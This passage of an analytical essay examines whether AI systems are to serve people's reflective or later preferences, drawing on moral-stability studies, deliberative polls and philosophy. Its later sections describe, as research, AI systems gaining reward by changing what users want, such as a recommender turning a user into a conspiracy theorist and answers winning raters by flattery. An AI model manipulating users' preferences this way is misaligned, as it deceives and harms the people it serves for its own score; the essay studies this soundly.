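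Participants labelled the 50 test cases after the dialogue, which makes the reported gain in accuracy harder to interpret. The model may have predicted their labels better because it had learned what they cared about, or partly because the conversation had fixed in their minds the features that the model later used. Some participants could have labelled the cases before any dialogue to help separate these explanations.

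*Reflecti-Mate* (2026) is a chatbot for people facing a personal decision. It asks questions that widen or deepen their thinking, and if they ask for its opinion, it replies that it cannot give advice. This design avoids the moral verdicts that Sharma and colleagues found, but the users in that study wanted verdicts. Many of them would probably go to a different chatbot, since most people in the three-way comparison preferred the agreeable one.

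Prompts to reflect also seem to work best for people who need them least. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) reviews experiments on *cognitive forcing*, which makes people reason for themselves, for instance by initially withholding the AI's suggestion. In one experiment, this reduced excessive reliance on average, but mostly among people who enjoy thinking hard. In another, participants engaged with the task when they felt able to work it out and otherwise followed the AI. An expert may find the delay tedious, while a beginner may benefit from it. An interface could adapt to each user, but someone would have to decide who needs to think more. The paper raises the question of whether that should be the system, the employer or the user.

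A developer who uses such prompts to collect training data should therefore record who ignored them. If half the users click through without thinking, their ratings are still momentary preferences, and averaging them with the others would hide the effect of reflection.

### What developers' guidelines say

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, says that Claude should not flatter people or try to increase their engagement with it or reliance on it. It says that whether reliance is acceptable depends partly on whether the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn programming, in which case Claude can simply write it, but another person may want to learn. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec also tells models not to flatter users or agree with them all the time, and to support people's ties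 with others, even when someone treats the assistant as a companion.

Anthropic's standard is an idealised preference, so it raises the same question of what *k\** is. The constitution leaves open how long the person should reflect, what she should know and what mood she should be in. This hardly matters for the code, because Claude can ask her what she wants. It matters more for a user who comes back every evening to ask whether her partner loves her. She might endorse the habit while it comforts her and reject it after the relationship ends, but Claude has to respond that evening, usually with only the conversation to go on.

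A guideline of this kind is also hard to check with the data companies collect most easily. Thumbs-up rates don't show whether people would endorse their reliance on an AI system, and Sharma and colleagues' results suggest that people sometimes give high approval to reliance they would not endorse. Anthropic could randomly assign users to versions of Claude that differ in how readily they provide a finished answer, then ask users after three months whether they wish Claude had done more or less for them. It would also need to reach people who had stopped using Claude, since those with the strongest regrets may be among them.

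## How reflection and questioning change preferences

A user who judges an assistant differently after three months may have learned how its advice turned out. But people also change their answers when nothing has happened in between, and months of talking to an assistant can change what someone wants. The later preference is poor evidence of what the user wanted all along if the waiting or the questioning produced it.

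### Asking the same moral question again

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured how often people change their answers without any obvious reason. Participants decided which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, and people could complete ten sessions in two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their details reordered so that people would be less likely to recognise them.

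In one pair, patient A would gain 25 years of life from the transplant, supports two elderly relatives, has waited five years and could work 10 hours a week afterwards. Patient B would gain 20 years, supports one relative, has waited seven years and could work 30 hours a week. About 63% of the answers favoured A.

For each pair of patients, Boerstler and colleagues define stability as the share of a person's answers that favoured the patient they chose more often. Among the 52 people in the main analysis, stability averaged 86–88% for the three disputed pairs and at least 99% for the three easy ones. Only five people gave the same answer every time for all six pairs. Someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would score about 59% on average, so 86% is less stable than it sounds. Someone with a true 86% chance of choosing one patient would give different answers on two occasions about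 24% of the time (2 · 0.86 · 0.14).

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain why participants' answers changed. Participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to revise it less than 2% of the time. They also spent longer on answers that departed from their usual one. Most changes came when the two patients were nearly tied by the participant's own standards, which Boerstler and colleagues estimated from all of their answers. Many of these participants may have had no firm preference between the two patients.

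*Moral Change or Noise?* used a similar design with 404 people, three to five sessions and eight facts about each patient. On average, people changed their answers to the repeated pairs 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. To separate noise from systematic change, the paper fits a model to each session that estimates how much weight the participant gave to each fact. It then measures how far the models from two sessions agree beyond chance:

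(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two models agree on 80% of pairs and chance alone would produce 50%, the score is 0.6. A participant whose answers vary while her models agree is probably applying the same standards unreliably. If her models diverge, her standards may have changed. The paper divides participants at the median of each measure:

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models of each session | People | Pattern over the sessions |
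|---|---|---|---|
| More stable | More stable | 147 | Relied on fewer facts as time went on |
| More stable | Less stable | 49 | Also relied on fewer facts, but started with more |
| Less stable | More stable | 55 | Kept using many facts in much the same way |
| Less stable | Less stable | 153 | Kept using many facts but shifted the weights |

The last row is hard to interpret because noisy answers also produce noisy models. The paper's measure of shifting weights adds up the changes from one session to the next, so it can only grow. Sessions further apart in time agreed slightly less (a correlation of −0.12), which is better evidence of real change, because pure noise would make sessions a day apart differ as much as sessions two weeks apart. So some people's standards probably drifted, but not by much.

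Even a systematic change in preferences need not be an improvement. People who came to rely on fewer facts about kidney patients may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been too tired to consider the rest.

Both kinds of instability make people harder to predict. When the researchers trained a separate model on each participant's choices, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people in the last row than for those in the first. The gap was 5 points for a single language model trained on everyone's answers, but that model was less accurate for every group. For people in the last row, a model trained on one session also tended to become less accurate over later sessions. Retraining it would help if their standards had changed, but not if their answers to the same question varied unpredictably from day to day.

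### A weekend of discussion

Because answers move this much by themselves, a study of deliberation needs a comparison group that answers the same questions twice without deliberating. The deliberative poll, in its full form, includes such a group. Organisers survey a random sample of the public and invite them to discuss the issues for a weekend. Participants get briefing materials that advisers with opposing views have checked, talk in small groups with a trained moderator, and question panels of experts who disagree. The groups don't vote or try to reach a consensus. Participants then fill in the same questionnaire again in private.

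Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, report on "America in One Room", which brought 526 registered voters to Dallas in September 2019. Another 844 people formed the control group. Participants rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). These are average ratings before and after the weekend for some of the 26 proposals on which the parties were furthest apart:

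| Proposal | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 7.1 → 4.7 | 3.3 → 2.4 |
| Keep protecting immigrants who arrived illegally as children | 4.6 → 6.1 | 8.7 → 9.3 |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before they apply to stay | 7.9 → 5.3 | 3.3 → 2.4 |
| Commit to the Paris climate agreement | 3.7 → 4.5 | 8.9 → 9.1 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 3.5 → 3.0 | 8.1 → 7.9 |
| Require zero-emission vehicles | 3.3 → 3.2 | 6.9 → 6.1 |

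The share of Republicans who wanted fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%. The control group hardly changed, so ordinary inconsistency cannot explain this shift. But it could partly explain why Republicans who had rated this proposal 10 gave it an average of 6.5 afterwards. Their ratings could only stay at 10 or fall, so even random changes would lower the average.

The control group cannot show what about the weekend changed people's minds. Sunstein has argued that group discussion often pushes people towards extremes, because they hear mostly one side's arguments and adjust their views to fit in with the group. Fishkin and colleagues reply that a deliberative poll presents both sides and keeps the final answers private. More than 90% of participants also strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group with his or her own views.

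These precautions deal with open pressure better than with framing. Someone still has to decide which proposals to discuss, which arguments to include and which experts to invite. On four of the five polarised immigration proposals, both parties moved towards a more welcoming policy. The case for that policy may have been stronger, or the materials and speakers may have presented it better. Advisers can check that each side is represented, but they have no neutral way to measure whether two sets of arguments are equally persuasive.

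Meeting people may also change opinions, apart from any arguments they make. In earlier deliberative polls where some people got only the information, those people changed their opinions little or not at all. Fishkin and colleagues expected friendly contact to make members of the two parties dislike each other less. A Republican who has spent three days with a likeable Democrat might soften on refugees out of goodwill. Independent studies would help, since Fishkin invented the method and, according to Democracy Journal, more or less runs it.

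The changes of opinion seem to have faded. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022) calls them short-run effects and includes a discussion question about why participants went back to their old views. The effects on behaviour lasted longer. Stanford CDDRL's *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement* reports large effects on turnout and voting nearly a year after the weekend, especially among people who had come to follow politics more closely.

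Fading does not prove that the weekend opinions were worse. A participant may have forgotten what she learned, or gone home to friends and news that gave her only one side. But a government that wants to act on the public's reflective preference has to choose between an opinion people held for a short time under good conditions and one they hold most of the time.

### How the order of arguments can decide the outcome

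Reflection can also lead the same person to different conclusions depending on where it starts. Suppose a woman is deciding how hospitals should allocate kidneys, on a scale from 0 (to whoever has waited longest) to 10 (to whoever would gain the most years of life). She starts at 5 and hears two sound arguments. One is that a kidney does more good if it adds 25 years of life rather than five. The other is that people who have waited their turn have a fair claim, whatever their age.

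Each argument moves her 4 points if she is undecided or already leans toward the side it supports, but only 1 point if she leans toward the other side. Her position stays between 0 and 10.

| Which argument she hears first | Start | After the first | After the second | After hearing both again in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life | 5 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Waiting time | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

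She has the same information in both rows and has heard nothing false. Hearing the arguments again moves the two results further apart. If she had heard only one order, she would probably describe her view as settled, and she might well confirm it on a later day.

She may have a good reason for giving the second argument less weight than the first. Once she accepts that extra years matter most, it makes sense to use waiting time only to break ties. She is then judging the second argument by a principle she took from the first, and it is hard to find an error to correct. But if she looks for flaws in whatever she disagrees with, as partisans do in some of the research that Fishkin and colleagues cite, it is fair to object that she should have given both arguments equal weight, and so ended at 5 either way.

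Answering a question can also change preferences. *Constructive Alignment* reviews research in which people valued an option more after choosing it and valued the rejected one less. This happened most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain, as many people's preferences about the disputed kidney patients probably are. An interviewer who asks about such a pair of patients may therefore create part of the preference she records.

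Researchers can test for these effects by randomly assigning groups to hear the arguments in different orders, rotating the moderators, and questioning everyone again after a week and after six months. If people reach the same view whichever order they hear, the order did not produce it. Agreement between groups with different moderators would rule out one persuasive moderator as the cause, and getting the same answers after a delay would rule out a passing mood. A briefing that every group read could still have biased them all in the same way.

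Comparing groups could also show whether people's final opinions depended on which group they joined. America in One Room had about 40 groups of 13 people. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 3 points, the average ratings of randomly formed groups of that size would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 3/√13, or 0.8 points. A much larger spread after the weekend would suggest that the group mattered. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* investigates whether an AI-assisted moderator can produce some of the effects of meeting face to face. If it can, running enough groups for such a test would be much cheaper.

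### When an AI system can change what people want

In these studies the organisers gain nothing if participants reach one conclusion instead of another. An AI system trained to satisfy people can earn more reward if they come to hold one preference instead of another, because some preferences are easier to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a person by a cognitive state *θ*, which is everything that affects how she judges what the system does, including her beliefs, mood and values. The system's action *a* affects both the outside world and the person's next *θ*. If we leave out the outside world for simplicity, *R*_*θ*(*a*) is the score that someone in state *θ* gives the action.

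In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob starts out disliking them. He scores −100 whenever the system shows him one and +10 whenever it doesn't. Seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores +100 for being shown more and −100 for being shown none. If the system stops, he goes back to his original state. Over three days, the totals are:

| What the system does | By Bob's initial preferences | By his preferences at each moment | By his final preferences |
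|---|---|---|---|
| Shows a theory every day | −300 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 300 |
| Never shows one | 30 | 30 | 30 |

A system that maximises either of the last two columns will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If the system uses his preferences at each moment, the change is worthwhile from the third day, once his later enthusiasm outweighs his initial dislike. If it uses his final preferences, the change is worthwhile after only one day, because his original preferences no longer count.

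Carroll and colleagues compare these columns to existing methods. A recommender system trained to maximise clicks over time counts each reaction as it happens. RLHF is closer to the last column because raters judge an answer after reading it. An answer that wins them over by flattery can therefore score well. If raters wait longer before judging, they have time to discover bad advice, but the system also has more time to change them.

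Judging by initial preferences seems safe in Bob's case but not in Diana's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She initially rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Exercise energises her, and afterwards she rates nudges at +100 and their absence at −100, even on days when she is tired. Her table would be identical to Bob's. Judging by initial preferences protects Bob but leaves Diana inactive, and judging by final preferences does the reverse. Anyone who wants the system to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana needs a reason other than these scores.

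Serving Bob's initial preferences also causes trouble if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants. The system will keep him that way and push him back if he starts to have doubts. Serving initial preferences can also change a person. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that serves his initial ambition will push him into that life and keep him there.

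Carroll and colleagues examine eight rules and find that each can either produce unwelcome influence or block nearly everything the system might do. The most cautious rule lets the system act only if every self the person could become would consider the result at least as good as doing nothing. This resembles the rule, discussed with Carlsmith's examples, that one option is better only if every defensible idealisation favours it. The cautious rule protects Bob and Derek but also prevents the trainer from helping Diana.

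Adding the two Bobs' scores assumes that a point means the same to both of them. The original Bob could lower his score for conspiracy theories to −1,000, so that three days of them would no longer be the better choice by his preferences at each moment. But the converted Bob could raise his own score in response, and both scores would then measure only a wish to win.

### Whether later approval is enough

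*Constructive Alignment* includes a condition of reflective endorsement, which limits how much a person may regret the course of events when she looks back at time *T*. The condition does not require a system to maximise the approval of her final self. Showing Bob conspiracy theories meets the condition because the converted Bob regrets nothing. A similar difficulty arises outside the model with the users who approved of disempowering conversations with Claude.

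The paper therefore adds other limits. One requires that factual errors underlying a person's preferences should not be expected to grow. This protects Bob if the theories are false, and it doesn't stand in Diana's way. But a system could also make people care more about status, say, without telling them anything untrue. For such cases the paper limits how far and how fast preferences may move away from a baseline, which is how they would have developed under some other policy:

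Σ *d*(*θ*ₜ with the system, *θ*ₜ under the baseline) ≤ *B*.

Here *d* is the distance between the expected preferences at time *t*, and *B* is the total influence allowed. The formula measures the size of a change but not its direction, so a *B* low enough to stop the system from making people more status-conscious may also stop it from making them kinder. The choice of baseline also matters. The paper suggests a human tutor as a possible baseline for an educational system, and acknowledges that a no-intervention baseline works badly where existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination.

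Another way to distinguish Diana's case from Bob's is by the source of the change. In *Post-AGI Economies*, Perrier (2026) counts a change in someone's preferences as manipulation when another agent's action alters how those preferences form and no price, compensation or assignment of rights takes account of this. Perrier treats a change as benign if it comes from the person's own learning or from public information. Someone who reads a health leaflet and starts to exercise would therefore count as a benign case, which is plausible.

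In the kidney example, both arguments are public and the woman learns from both. An assistant could still steer her from 5 to 8, towards favouring years of life, just by mentioning them first. It would have said nothing false, and she would agree that she had thought the matter through. A rule against manipulation therefore has to cover how a system selects and orders information, as well as whether the information is true.

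### Which self has authority

Philosophers have discussed the same problem in cases that don't involve machines. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argues that some experiences teach people what they could not have learned in any other way and also change what they care about. Her best-known example is having a first child. A woman who has no children cannot know what being a mother would be like for her, and becoming one may change what she wants. Paul concludes that she cannot decide in the usual way, by imagining each life and choosing the one she expects to value more, but that she can still decide whether she wants to discover who she would become.

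If Paul is right, thinking harder before the decision cannot give the woman the knowledge she lacks. Critics reply that she can ask parents how they feel and treat their answers as evidence about herself, as people often do. But those parents answer with preferences that parenthood gave them, so their satisfaction may be evidence that she would be glad afterwards without showing whether that later gladness should count now. The "as judged by themselves" standard for nudges has the same problem, which Paul and Sunstein discussed together in 2019.

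Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), does not give any one self complete authority. The person making the decision gives weight to her past, present and future selves and chooses what does best by the weighted total. In a simple version of Bob's case, only selves who actually come to exist have a say. If the original Bob has weight *w* and the converted Bob 1 − *w*, the conspiracy theories win when

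−300*w* + 300(1 − *w*) > 30,

which is true when *w* is below 0.45. So the original Bob needs a weight of at least 45% to keep the system from converting him. Diana's numbers are the same, so the same weight would stop the trainer from nudging her. Pettigrew's method can treat the two differently only if Diana's energised self deserves more weight than the converted Bob, and the reason probably has to do with how each came about.

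Writers on *adaptive preferences* ask when the way a preference formed should count against it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discusses the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. People may likewise stop wanting what they cannot have, without noticing why. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum worried about people who have lived with deprivation for so long that they report being content with very little. A government that went by their stated preferences would conclude that they needed nothing more.

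Yet adapting to circumstances is often reasonable. A runner who loses the use of her legs may come to love wheelchair basketball, and it would be insulting to call that preference a symptom. In 2009, Donald Bruckner defended many adaptive preferences and proposed separating good ones from bad ones by whether the person endorses them. The runner rightly passes his test, but the converted Bob would pass it too.

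A more demanding test is to tell people how their preference arose before asking whether they endorse it. Someone could show Bob that the system chose those videos because his later enthusiasm raised its score, and tell Diana the same about her nudges. Diana has often been both tired and energised, so she can compare the two states from experience, as Mill recommended. If she still wants the nudges, her approval is good evidence. Bob's approval would be much weaker evidence if he dismissed the explanation as part of the conspiracy, and people who have abandoned such beliefs might be better judges of them. The woman deciding whether to have a child cannot consult anyone who has lived both lives. Mothers remember life before children, but they cannot know what the following decades would have been like without them, and women who never had children know only life without them.
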